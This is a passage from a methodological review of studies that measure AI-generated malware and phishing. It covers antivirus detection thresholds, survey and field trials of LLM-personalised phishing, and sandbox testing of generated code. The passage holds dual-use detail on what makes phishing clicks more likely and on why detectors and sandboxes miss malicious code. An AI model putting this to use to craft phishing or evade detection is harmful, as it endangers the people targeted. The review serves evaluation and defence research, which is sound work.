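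The result also depends on how many engines must flag a file before it counts as detected. In *MalGEN*, between three and five engines flagged the median sample, so at least half of the samples count as detected if the threshold is one engine, and at least half count as undetected if it is ten. The Malla scores use a threshold of one. The drop from 0.65 to 0.63 in the table comes from one DarkGPT program that only one engine flagged.

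Many researchers choose by habit how many antivirus engines must flag a file before they count it as malicious. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 50 counted a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it. Zhu and colleagues then had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for over a year. The engines' labels often changed, and more than half of the changes reversed the next day. Some engines also tended to copy each other's labels, so five detections may include fewer than five independent ones.

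To check accuracy, the team made 120 new versions of known ransomware and 236 harmless programs. Some engines, including well-regarded ones, raised false alarms about harmless programs whose code the team had scrambled. Software companies also scramble code to protect their products from copying. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a properly set threshold smooths out the daily changes well, but that a threshold of one engine is too low. Of the 115 papers, 104 relied on a single scan, so a result might have been different a day later.

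VirusTotal advises against using its scans to judge antivirus products. Its page *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that it runs command-line versions of the engines, which may lack features of the desktop products, such as monitoring a program's behaviour. Some engines also use different sensitivity settings from the ones customers get. Ransomware that no engine flags on VirusTotal might still set off an alarm on an office computer when it starts encrypting files. Because VirusTotal's result describes a file that isn't running, on one day, "undetected" probably overstates how often the file would get past a well-protected victim's defences.

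Lin and colleagues also used VirusTotal's records to look for signs that criminals had used the services' output. They found no earlier reports of the programs their test requests had produced. They also compared the phishing output with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages, and found nothing similar enough to count as a match. These results are only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the output. VirusTotal identifies a file by a code that changes if a single character does, and a language model rarely writes the same long program twice, so criminals could have used the services every day without leaving a match.

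### Asking people to spot the phishing

Researchers ask people whether an email is believable, because a scan can't show that. Lin and colleagues recruited US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had 83 usable responses after removing people who rushed or didn't finish. Each participant saw nine emails and nine websites and answered "yes", "no" or "sort of" to whether each was phishing. The items came from three pools of 30: phishing from the criminal services and apps, phishing that others had reported before GPT-3.5 came out, and genuine messages or sites. The genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

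| Type of item | Emails called phishing | Websites called phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the services and apps | 78% | 73% |
| Other phishing | 69% | 58% |
| Genuine | 39% | 45% |

(The paper has 39.2% for genuine emails but also a count of 93 out of 250, which is 37.2%.)

Participants recognised the AI-written phishing more often than the other phishing, which tempers the impression from the readability scores that several services wrote excellent emails. The difference for emails is about nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points if all the answers were independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person judged several emails and each email had several judges. The difference for websites is larger and more certain.

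The comparison may reflect the requests more than the writing. Lin and colleagues found that 77% of the AI-written emails contained an urgent attempt to get personal information, against 30% of the others. The sellers had asked for that kind of email in their advertisements. People with any security training know to distrust such emails, whether or not AI wrote them.

Participants also called almost two in five genuine emails phishing, so much of the 78% recognition rate could reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to tell phishing from genuine email. Studies need genuine emails to separate the two, because someone who calls every email phishing will catch all of the phishing.

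Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* uses it to score a 40-email test that mixes safe and phishing messages. The measure is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of phishing messages that a person calls phishing, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that the person calls phishing. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of zero, no matter how often the person guesses "phishing".

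For the pooled Malla results, with "sort of" counted as a no, $d'$ is about 1.05 for the AI-written emails and 0.78 for the other phishing emails. For websites, the corresponding values are 0.74 and 0.33. A $d'$ of 1.05 corresponds to being right about 70% of the time on an even mix of phishing and genuine examples, and 0.33 corresponds to about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. So people found the AI-written phishing easier to identify than the other phishing, but they weren't especially good at identifying either.

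The false alarms also suggest that people would recognize less phishing in an ordinary inbox. About two thirds of the emails in the survey were phishing. If only one email in 100 were phishing and people kept the same habits, they would wrongly reject about 50 genuine emails for every phishing email they caught. People could not work that way, so they must be more trusting at work than they were in the survey, and would therefore miss more phishing. *Email fraud* describes another test with both kinds of email and includes a similar caution that laboratory tasks may inflate detection rates.

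There are biases in the other direction too. The AI-written emails had no sender addresses or links, so Lin and colleagues hid these details for all emails. They acknowledge that a suspicious address might have given some of the emails away.

### Emails personalised from social media

Two surveys from 2026 used newer models and personal information, and at first sight their results look much more worrying. In the first, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), five language models wrote phishing emails based on public Instagram posts from 200 people. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. They produced 17,916 emails, and the researchers sent none of them.

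Three language models then judged each email on eight yes-or-no features. They rated 99.7% of GPT-4's emails as persuasive, compared with 33% of real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. The models agreed with human annotators on nearly 98% of labels in a sample, which shows that they applied the definitions as people did, but not that 99.7% of the emails would persuade anyone. The score is also too close to the maximum to separate stronger emails from weaker ones. The volunteers' authenticity ratings in the app-store study had the same problem.

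For the human part, the researchers recruited 70 US adults and split them into two groups. One group rated AI-written phishing and the other rated phishing from the APWG database, with 35 emails of each type. Everyone saw three phishing emails and two genuine ones, again from Enron. These are the average suspicion ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Phishing emails | Genuine emails | Difference |
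|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing from APWG | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

The AI-written phishing seemed slightly less suspicious than genuine email. The genuine emails show that the two groups were about equally wary in general, so the large gap between 2.75 and 4.44 can't be due to one group being more trusting.

The genuine emails are a weak standard for comparison because people rated them around 3, the middle of the scale. This is less surprising given that the emails were internal correspondence between strangers at a company that went bankrupt more than 20 years ago. An email could therefore seem less suspicious than these and still seem suspicious. Current emails that the participants had some reason to receive would have been a harder standard, although they are difficult to obtain without invading someone's privacy.

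The APWG emails are also an easy comparison because they come from a database of reported phishing, so someone had already spotted them. The most successful phishing emails are presumably under-represented, which favours the AI-written emails in the 2026 survey. The Malla survey's comparison group had the same bias, but its AI-written emails still did worse, which makes that result more convincing.

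A bigger limitation is that the raters weren't the targets. They saw emails that models had personalised for other people, with the identifying details removed, so they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether it was right about the person's job or holiday. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues say they measured how plausible the emails seemed to a neutral reader, not whether attacks would succeed. For ethical reasons, they chose not to test the emails on the targets.

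### Emails about the participant's own job

In the second survey, the targets themselves rated the emails. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, recruited 180 working adults in the US, asked about their jobs, and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of them. The emails used four levels of detail. Level 1 had only the name of the workplace, level 2 added the person's name and job title, level 3 added their responsibilities, and level 4 added a co-worker and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

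| Level of detail | Average convincingness | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 64.3 | 43.0% |

These figures come from 1,436 ratings. The clearest difference is between levels 1 and 4, at 7.6 points for convincingness (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.1). The effect is real but modest, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. The comparison group is the least detailed AI-written email. The survey had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made phishing more convincing. It also had no genuine emails, so it can't show whether participants could distinguish phishing from normal messages.

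Asking the targets to rate the emails was useful because they noticed mistakes about themselves. When participants explained their ratings, a third of their comments about personal details counted against the email. One person objected to a mention of lesson plans because they didn't write any. An outside rater would probably have marked the same email as well personalised. This is a reason for caution about the low suspicion ratings in the Instagram study, where nobody could catch such an error.

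*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier small pilot by the same group, compared AI with human writers. Each of 25 participants received 12 text messages personalised for them, half written by GPT-4 and half by students who had about 15 minutes to write up to four. Participants ranked the messages and marked the point above which they would intend to click. They intended to click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference of 6.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's. The researchers had discarded about a third of the students' messages for poor quality, which would have favoured the students, but the students were still beginners. The subject of the message seems to have mattered more than the writer, since participants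 intended to click on 38% of messages about their jobs and fewer than 20% of those about hobbies or social media posts.

### Why a stated click is not a click

In the workplace survey, participants said they would open the link in 37% of cases overall, even though the researchers had already told them that the emails were simulated phishing. People are unlikely to intend to click that often on a link they know is phishing, so participants were probably answering a slightly different question, such as whether the email might have fooled them. Their answers are useful, but they don't predict what participants would do.

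Survey answers can understate or overstate how often people would click a link in a real email. People in a survey read each email with care because they are paid to judge it, whereas at work they may open a link while thinking about something else. This would make real clicks more common than stated ones. Other differences would make them less common. Saying you would click carries no risk, and a survey email always arrives, whereas a real one may go to a spam folder or carry a warning banner. Francia and colleagues also gave participants no option to ignore the email, which is probably what most people do with a message that doesn't interest them. Participants who would have ignored it had to choose one of the four answers offered, and some may have chosen to click the link.

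Nobody knows how large these biases are, so researchers can't convert the 43% into a real click-through rate. The figures are more reliable for comparing emails that people judged under the same conditions, but even that ranking could change in a real inbox. For example, a co-worker's name might make an email more convincing in a survey but also prompt a real recipient to ask that co-worker about it. To find out, researchers have to send messages and record what recipients do.

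None of the researchers asked participants whether they would also have entered a password on the linked page. *Email fraud* treats entering a password as a sign of greater vulnerability than clicking the link.

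## Running generated malware in a sandbox

Compilation checks and antivirus scans can't show whether an AI-generated program does any damage, so some researchers run it in a sandbox. They mostly use sandboxes that malware analysts built long before language models could write code.

### How a sandbox run works

A malware sandbox usually has a host computer, which manages the tests, and one or more *virtual machines*, which are computers simulated in software. For each test, the open-source sandbox CAPE runs the suspect file in a fresh virtual machine, called the guest.

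Researchers begin by installing an operating system and other software on the guest. Their choices affect the result, since a program written to attack one version of an office application will do nothing on a machine without that version. The guest also needs to contain files if the test is to show whether malware steals them. CAPE's introduction to sandboxing suggests leaving signs of normal use, such as documents, cookies and a browsing history.

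When the guest is ready, the researchers save a *snapshot*, a copy of the machine's complete state that they can restore later. O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. Automation*, from a handbook for malware analysts, also recommends recording the machine's files, settings and memory as a baseline so that analysts can see what a program changed.

The virtual machine that runs the malware must not be able to reach anyone else's computer. Some teams disconnect it from every network, while others connect it to a program that imitates the internet and answers the malware's requests.

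The host then copies the suspect file into the guest and starts it. Windows programs do most things, such as opening a file or starting another program, by calling functions in the application programming interface (API) that Windows provides. CAPE intercepts and logs these calls. It also captures network traffic, takes screenshots and saves copies of files that the program creates, changes or deletes. CAPE's *Analysis Results* also describes a log of errors inside the guest, which can help researchers tell a program that crashed from one that had nothing to do.

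The run has a time limit, often a few minutes. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites evidence that the amount of code a malware sample executes levels off after two minutes. *MLRan* (2025), a dataset of ransomware behaviour, also provides evidence that two minutes is enough for most freshly collected samples. But monitoring slows a program down. The 2023 study's own monitoring tool increased the run times of 1,000 samples by 125% on average, so two minutes in that sandbox equalled less than one minute on an ordinary computer.

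At the end of each run, the sandbox compiles its logs into a behaviour report, and the host restores the snapshot. Without the reset, one piece of ransomware might encrypt all the dummy files and leave none for the next to encrypt.

### Cuckoo and CAPE

Cuckoo, the sandbox used in the app-store study, began in 2010 as a Google Summer of Code student project and reached version 1.0 in 2014. Its owner archived the official repository on 26 April 2021, more than three years before the app-store preprint. According to a notice there, version 2 is unmaintained and a rewrite is planned. The developers of Cuckoo 3 describe it as a development version and advise against relying on it for regular work.

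CAPE is based on the first version of Cuckoo. CAPE's developers released it in 2016 and a new edition, CAPEv2, in 2019. They have kept it up to date with newer versions of Windows. It can also extract hidden code that a program unpacks only while running.

An unmaintained sandbox can still give useful results for simple programs, but it may have trouble with software written for newer systems. A program that fails for that reason gets the same score as one that never worked. Anyone repeating the app-store tests would do better to use a maintained sandbox and report its version and settings.

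### From a behaviour report to a measurement

A behaviour report may list thousands of function calls, most of them routine. Researchers have to decide which calls matter, depending on whether they want to know if the program ran, did something suspicious, or did what was requested.

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* treats a sample as having run if it made at least 50 calls to Windows functions. A harmless program can meet this low threshold, and so can a broken one that starts, displays an error message and closes.

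To identify suspicious behaviour, researchers compare the report with a set of rules, which CAPE calls signatures. Both its administrators and its users write them. Each signature has a severity (generally from 1 to 3), a confidence from 1 to 100 and a weight. According to CAPE's *Signatures*, the overall maliciousness score uses the product of the three:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{weight} \times \text{severity} \times \text{confidence}$$

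The volunteer who writes a rule also sets its confidence figure, by estimating how unlikely a false alarm is. The final score therefore depends partly on these estimates and is not purely a measurement of the program.

One of the tutorial's example rules matches too much. Its description refers to creating a Windows program file, but it searches every file that the sample accessed, so opening an existing program would trigger it. Even a version that worked as described would match any ordinary software installer. Defenders can tolerate such a rule because an analyst will look at the alert, but a study that counts every match as a malicious effect would include the false alarms in its results.

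Researchers need a more specific check to tell whether a program did what was requested. For ransomware, they could put 100 dummy documents on the guest, run the program and count how many documents they can still open. Lin and colleagues similarly ran exploits against a call-centre system and looked for changes in its database. These checks are laborious because every request needs its own test, whereas a general set of rules works on any sample.

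### AI-generated scripts compared with real malware

Pianese and colleagues used general rules but came closer to testing whether a generated script did the specific job requested. They compared each script with a real piece of malware that did the job they had described to the model. They ran both on copies of the same virtual machine and measured how far the two triggered the same rules.

The scripts were in PowerShell, a command language that comes with Windows. Administrators use it to automate their work, and attackers like it partly because it is already on the victim's computer. The researchers collected 817 full malicious scripts and 1,127 single-line commands, with a plain-language description of each. They held back 236 of these 1,944 samples for testing and trained four openly available models on the rest. Each model then wrote code from the descriptions of the 236 held-back samples.

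The test set contains 15% of the full scripts and 10% of the single-line commands, or about 123 scripts and 113 commands. Single-line commands therefore make up nearly half of the samples behind the headline results. Pianese and colleagues don't report separate results for the two groups, although a single command should be much easier to reproduce than a full script.

The held-back samples came from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in their original training. Pianese and colleagues consider this risk negligible because they added new descriptions and removed obfuscation (scrambling that hides what code does). But only a quarter of the full scripts they started with showed signs of obfuscation, so most were already public in readable form. The generated scripts often differed considerably in wording from the real ones, which is better evidence against memorisation.

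The rules came from SigmaHQ, a public collection that defenders use to find signs of attack in computer logs. The team used 198 of them, covering processes, files, network connections and PowerShell activity, and left out rules that any PowerShell script would trigger.

Let $T_i$ be the set of rules that real sample $i$ triggers and $G_i$ the set that the generated version triggers. The strictest measure, the exact match ratio, is the share of samples for which $G_i = T_i$. The others measure partial agreement:

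$$J_i = \frac{|G_i \cap T_i|}{|G_i \cup T_i|} \qquad D_i = \frac{2\,|G_i \cap T_i|}{|G_i| + |T_i|} \qquad \Delta_i = |G_i \cup T_i| - |G_i \cap T_i|$$

The vertical bars mean the number of rules in a set, $\cap$ means the rules that both versions triggered, and $\cup$ means the rules that at least one of them triggered. $J_i$ is the Jaccard index, the shared rules as a fraction of all the rules triggered. $D_i$, the Dice coefficient, gives the shared rules more weight. $\Delta_i$ is the number of rules that only one version triggered.

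Suppose a real sample triggers six rules, A to F. These are the scores for four possible generated versions:

| Rules triggered by the generated version | Exact match | Jaccard | Dice | Differing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | no | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F, H | no | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1 |
| none | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6 |

The Jaccard index weights every rule equally. If A to E were preparatory steps and F were the encryption of the victim's files, the version in the second row would have failed at the only harmful step and still scored 0.83. Pianese and colleagues describe small differences like this as near misses that capture the core behaviour. That may be true of most of them, but it can't be established from the scores alone.

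The researchers analysed only the 212 of 236 real samples that triggered at least one rule. For the best of the four models, 48.4% of the generated versions matched exactly and the median Jaccard index was 84.5%. The other three models had exact match ratios of 46.6%, 41.3% and 30.8%. When the researchers compressed the models to run on modest hardware, the exact match ratios ranged from 32.0% to 40.2%.

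The paper's abstract gives the best model's figures as if they described AI-generated malware in general. With about 212 samples, the 95% confidence interval for 48.4% runs from roughly 42% to 55%, so the order of the top models could also be partly chance. (The exact denominator is uncertain, because 48.4% isn't a possible share of 212. It would be 48.1% for 102 matches and 48.6% for 103.)

The median score of 84.5% doesn't show how badly the imperfect samples did. Since 48.4% of the samples have a perfect score, the median falls just below that group, close to the best of the imperfect scores. It is also the midpoint between 5/6 and 6/7, the scores in the second and third rows of the table, so the two middle samples may each have differed from the real malware by one rule. This fits the median number of differing rules, which was one. Pianese and colleagues describe the scores as generally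 concentrated towards the high end.

A high Jaccard index would be more persuasive alongside a baseline for unrelated samples. Many malicious scripts do similar things, such as downloading a file and running it, and might trigger several of the same rules whatever their purpose. A score of 0.845 would be strong evidence that the model had followed its description if two randomly chosen real samples typically scored 0.2, but much weaker evidence if they typically scored 0.7. The paper doesn't report this baseline, which the researchers could calculate from runs they have already done.

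### Programs without a real counterpart

*MalGEN* has no reference samples. The researchers wrote 120 general descriptions of malicious behaviour and gave each to eight openly available models, once for Windows and once for Linux. Of the 1,920 attempts, 977 (51%) produced an executable, a file that a computer can run as a program. The rate ranged from 35% to 81% across models.

The researchers call these executables functional, but their success rate measures whether the build finished, and a program that builds without error can still fail when it runs. They ran the samples in Cuckoo but don't report how many worked as intended, so at most 51% of attempts produced a program that worked as described. Most of the 943 failures came from faulty code, missing libraries or incompatible components.

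*MalGEN* also cites an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 wrote 400 variants of existing malware, of which 211 (53%) compiled. Models may have improved since then despite the similar rate, because the tests differed. The newer test used small models, which ran on the researchers' own machines and wrote programs from descriptions rather than from existing malware.

To identify what the 977 programs did, the team passed records of their behaviour to a tool called MalXCap, which predicts capabilities from them:

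| Predicted capability | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Scanning | 67.3% |
| Exploring installed software | 32.7% |
| Ransomware that encrypts files | 32.7% |
| Injecting code into other programs | 30.4% |
| Capturing input | 30.0% |
| Altering configuration | 14.8% |
| Modifying the Windows registry | 13.4% |

The paper describes these as capabilities the programs exhibited, but the ransomware figure is a prediction by software, not a count of programs that made files unreadable. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 120 descriptions specified encryption. If a tenth of them did, the 32.7% probably includes a lot of false positives. If two thirds did, about half of the ransomware probably failed. Comparing each program's capabilities with its own description would settle this, and the team already had both.

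Another result raises the same doubt. All 977 samples showed at least three tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. But the models failed to produce an executable in about half of all attempts, so at least some of the executables they did produce probably did nothing useful to an attacker. The build process could be responsible for the labels, because it packs the generated code and its libraries into one file, which may have to unpack itself and inspect the system before any of the generated code runs. Hidden or scrambled files and searches for system information, files and folders were among the most common techniques in the samples. Testing a harmless program packed in the same way would show how many of these labels come from the packing, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

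The team also tested whether detectors would flag the samples. About 46% evaded every antivirus engine on VirusTotal. Seven machine-learning detectors, which the team had trained on earlier malware and harmless programs, then classified the samples by the function calls they had made in the sandbox. The detectors' accuracy was 85% to 94% on held-back examples of those programs and 65% to 78% on the generated samples.

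The paper concludes that the generated programs perform real malicious actions, which the detectors can detect even though antivirus engines often miss them. This is reasonable, but the detectors' errors weaken the conclusion. The paper gives each detector's precision, the share of flagged programs that really are malicious. Precision would be 100% if every program in the test were malicious, so the test must have included harmless ones, which the paper doesn't describe. The figures are roughly consistent with equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs. On that assumption, the best detector flagged 76% of the generated programs and about 19% of the harmless ones. A flag from that detector is therefore some evidence that a program behaves maliciously, but far from proof.

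### Working code that looks harmless

A sandbox produces a false negative when code that could do damage elsewhere does nothing notable during the test. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* that some malware looks inactive in a sandbox but works where its author meant it to run. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* cites estimates that 40% to 80% of modern malware contains at least one feature meant to hinder analysis. Those figures are for malware from criminals, and code that an LLM writes from a plain request may be less likely to have such features.

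The more ordinary causes probably matter more for generated code. *MLRan* lists corrupted files and incompatible operating systems among the reasons samples fail to run. A program may also need a library that the researchers didn't install, or an event that never happens during the test. For example, a keylogger records nothing if nobody types, so Pianese and colleagues replayed recorded keystrokes. They also intercepted the scripts' internet requests and answered them with dummy programs, so that scripts that had to download something could continue.

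The sandboxes in the *MalGEN* tests had no network connection, which the researchers suggest is the likely reason they found few signs of data theft or communication with an attacker's server. A program that collects passwords but fails to send them looks incomplete in the sandbox report, even if it would have succeeded on a connected computer.

The rules can also miss malicious code. In the PowerShell study, 24 of the 236 real samples, all malicious scripts or commands, triggered no rule in the sandbox, a miss rate of about one in ten. Some of the 24 may be single commands that do very little by themselves. A study without real samples could not estimate this miss rate and would presumably count such cases as harmless output.

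These problems make the measured effect too low, but they can also make it too high when the score depends on similarity to a real sample. If the real malware and the generated version both stop early because the same piece of software is missing, they may trigger the same one or two rules and count as an exact match. Leaving out real samples that trigger no rules removes the worst cases, but not pairs that stop after triggering the first rule.

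Sandbox reports can also differ by chance. CAPE's introduction to sandboxing warns that automated analysis "is not deterministic", so the same program may produce a slightly different report each time it runs. Researchers could measure this variation by running each real sample twice and comparing the reports. If only 80% of these pairs matched exactly, for example, an exact match ratio of 48.4% would look considerably better.

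The results may also understate the danger because all the models in both studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the best models of late 2026 are far better at programming. The results don't show what an attacker could get from one of those newer models, and the attacker would first have to get past its safeguards.

### Harmless code that looks malicious

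False positives come mainly from rules that match ordinary behaviour. For example, backup software reads many files, and a program that updates itself downloads and runs code. Pianese and colleagues removed the rules that any script would trigger, but they didn't report how often the remaining 198 match administrators' legitimate scripts. This gap matters less for their comparison with real malware than it would for a simple count of suspicious programs, because a harmless script would score high only if it triggered the same rules as a particular malicious one.

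Some rules can also match an attempt that fails. The PowerShell logs contain the text of the commands a script runs, so a rule that looks for certain words in that text may match a command that then ends in an error. The score would count that command the same as one that worked.

The surest way to guard against false positives is to run harmless programs through the whole process. If a study's method labels 30% of generated programs as ransomware, but also labels 25% of harmless programs built in the same way as ransomware, most of the ransomware labels are probably false positives. The app-store study has no such comparison, so its false positive rate is unknown.

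### A machine without defences

A program that does exactly what the request asked in a sandbox may still fail against a company. Pianese and colleagues switched off the security features on their virtual machine to represent an attacker who can already run code on a computer. They also installed some attack tools that certain samples need. Both choices make sense for testing whether the code can work, since we learn little about a model from a script that antivirus software blocks. But an ordinary office computer has its defences switched on and no attack tools installed, so the results overstate what the same scripts would achieve there.

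Pianese and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbox lacks the noise and monitoring of a live company network. They say they were measuring whether models can reproduce the behaviour of real malware, not whether the code could get past modern security products.

Their choice of rules makes the gap between those two questions especially wide, because SigmaHQ's rules are written to help defenders notice attacks. A script that triggers the same six rules as real malware behaves like that malware, but it also sets off six alarms that a well-monitored company might already use. A script that did the same damage but triggered only one of the rules would get a much lower score, even though it could well be more dangerous.

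## Sending test phishing messages to people

A phishing email works only if somebody acts on it, so researchers have to test it on people rather than on an isolated machine. Sending the email and recording what people do avoids the main weakness of the surveys, in which people rated emails or said how they would respond. But the result depends on who received the email, what they were expecting and which action the researchers counted. These differ so much between studies that published click rates for AI-written phishing range from about 4% to more than 50%.

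### The parts of a phishing trial

Researchers first need recipients. They can recruit volunteers, or they can work with an employer that already sends its staff simulated phishing as training. Volunteers know that they have joined some kind of study, even if they don't know what it tests. An employer can include almost everyone who works there, but its staff may have had years of practice at spotting test emails. (Both routes raise problems of consent and debriefing, which a later section covers.)

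The researchers then randomly divide the recipients into groups and send each group a different kind of message. Random assignment matters because people differ a lot in how readily they click. If personalised emails went to professors and generic ones to technicians, nobody could tell whether the emails or the jobs caused a difference in clicks.

At least one group should get a comparison message. To measure uplift, a person should write that message from the same information the AI was given, so that ideally only the author differs. Comparing AI-written emails with crude spam would show only whether they work better than crude spam.

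Some messages never arrive, because the address is out of use or a spam filter blocks them. Researchers often have the filter let test messages through, since they want to measure how people react. The click rate in such a trial is the rate among people who received the message. An attacker whose emails had to get past the filter would get fewer clicks, but the trial doesn't measure how many fewer.

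Each message contains a link with its own code, which lets the researchers' server log which message produced a click. The link leads somewhere harmless, usually a page explaining the test. Security software sometimes opens links automatically to check them, so researchers have to make sure the log contains only people's clicks.

Finally, the researchers choose an outcome:

- An *open* means that the recipient's mail program displayed the message. Researchers usually detect this when the program downloads a tiny image, which is unreliable because some programs block images and others download them in advance.
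- A *click* means that someone pressed the link.
- *Entered credentials* means that someone went on to type a username and password into the page behind the link.
- A *report* means that the recipient alerted the security team, which is a success for the defender.

The trials of AI-written phishing described below all counted clicks.

### A trial with 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of personalised AI-written phishing so far. The trial tested four kinds of email on staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's compulsory phishing training.

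Two of the four kinds of email were generic, each with a single text for all its recipients. GPT-4o wrote one, and the researchers adapted the other from the university's earlier training exercises. The other two kinds were personalised. Language models wrote most of these emails automatically, using public information about each recipient, and a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 by hand within a strict time limit.

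The team found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 people and could personalise emails only for them. It randomly chose 100 of the 4,010 to get the researcher's emails and 600 to get generic ones, and sent AI-personalised emails to the remaining 3,310. The other 3,731 people got generic emails, with each of the two versions going to a random half.

A week before the first test email, the team told all staff that phishing training was coming, without giving dates, and asked them to delete anything suspicious. It sent the emails over two weeks during working hours. The spam filter let them all through, and anyone who clicked saw a page about recognising phishing.

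| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks as share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, from a template | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent. Its other three figures are shares of emails delivered.)

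Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the research institute where some of the team work, gives a factor of 2.4 (10.0% divided by 4.1%). The two figures use different baselines, but the bigger problem is that both partly compare different populations. About 85% of the people who received a generic email had no public information available about them, so they could never have received a personalised one.

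The 600 people with public information who got generic emails provide a fairer comparison, and the paper's appendix has their results:

| Recipients and email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information, AI-personalised email | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Public information, generic email | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| No public information, generic email | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

Among people who could have received either kind of email, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.5. This is clear evidence that the personalised emails worked better, but the effect is smaller than the paper's own estimate of 2.74, which lies outside the interval.

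People without public information may have clicked less because more of them had accounts they seldom used. Emails sent to them also failed to arrive more often, which fits that explanation. But among these people, 79% of the AI-written generic emails arrived, compared with 88% of the template emails. The team had split the group at random, and the gap is far too large to be chance, so the emails themselves or how the team sent them must also have affected delivery. This makes little difference to the main result. If we count every email sent, not just those that arrived, the factor is 1.9 instead of 1.8.

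The personalised and generic emails also had different subjects and senders, and staff may have recognised the template from earlier training. The factor of 1.8 is therefore the combined effect of these differences and the personal details. A generic email on the same subject, from the same sender, would have isolated the effect of the personal details.

### More information, fewer clicks

The team divided the people who got AI-personalised emails into three groups of similar size, by the length of the profile a model had written about them. The click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and only 6.3% for long ones. If more information made phishing more effective, one would expect longer profiles to have higher click rates.

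Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing the details and drifting away from them. Their measurements only weakly support this. The typical email contained 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for the other groups. It's hard to believe that such a small difference halved the click rate.

The recipients themselves may have differed. Someone with a long public profile probably gets a lot of unsolicited professional email and may be quick to ignore it. The generic emails offer a partial check on this. Across both versions of the generic email, 10 of 183 people with short profiles clicked, as did 10 of 183 people with long ones. As far as such small numbers can show, people with long profiles weren't warier of phishing in general, but they could still have been warier of the kind of email the models wrote for them.

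For this group, the personalised emails (6.3%) did hardly better than the generic ones (5.5%). Nearly all the benefit of personalisation came from people the models had written less about.

### The researcher's emails

Recipients clicked on the emails the researcher wrote by hand more than twice as often as on the AI-personalised ones, which had a click rate of 10.4%. The handwritten set got 24 clicks from 99 emails, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 34% for the true rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The team chose the 100 recipients at random from everyone with public information, which makes the comparison fair.

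However, the study compared one skilled writer with a few small models. To protect privacy and to represent an attacker who wanted to avoid detection, the team used openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that it could run on its own hardware. Czybik and colleagues reasonably treat their AI result as a lower bound on what better models could achieve. They also describe the researcher's emails as an upper bound, which is less justified, because a better model, or a better writer with more time, could get more than 24%.

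The warning before the trial probably reduced clicks too. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who hadn't been warned clicked more often. Every group received the same warning, so it doesn't obviously favour one kind of email. But training usually teaches people to recognise familiar kinds of phishing, and the generic emails were more familiar. If the training helped mainly against those, personalisation would make less difference among untrained people, though they would click more overall.

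Letting the emails bypass the spam filter may have made little difference, because when the university's filter examined 3,949 of them, it flagged only one.

### Four groups of about 25

An earlier, much smaller trial had much higher click rates. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and didn't mention phishing or that clicks were logged until afterwards. They used a spreadsheet function to assign participants to four groups at random.

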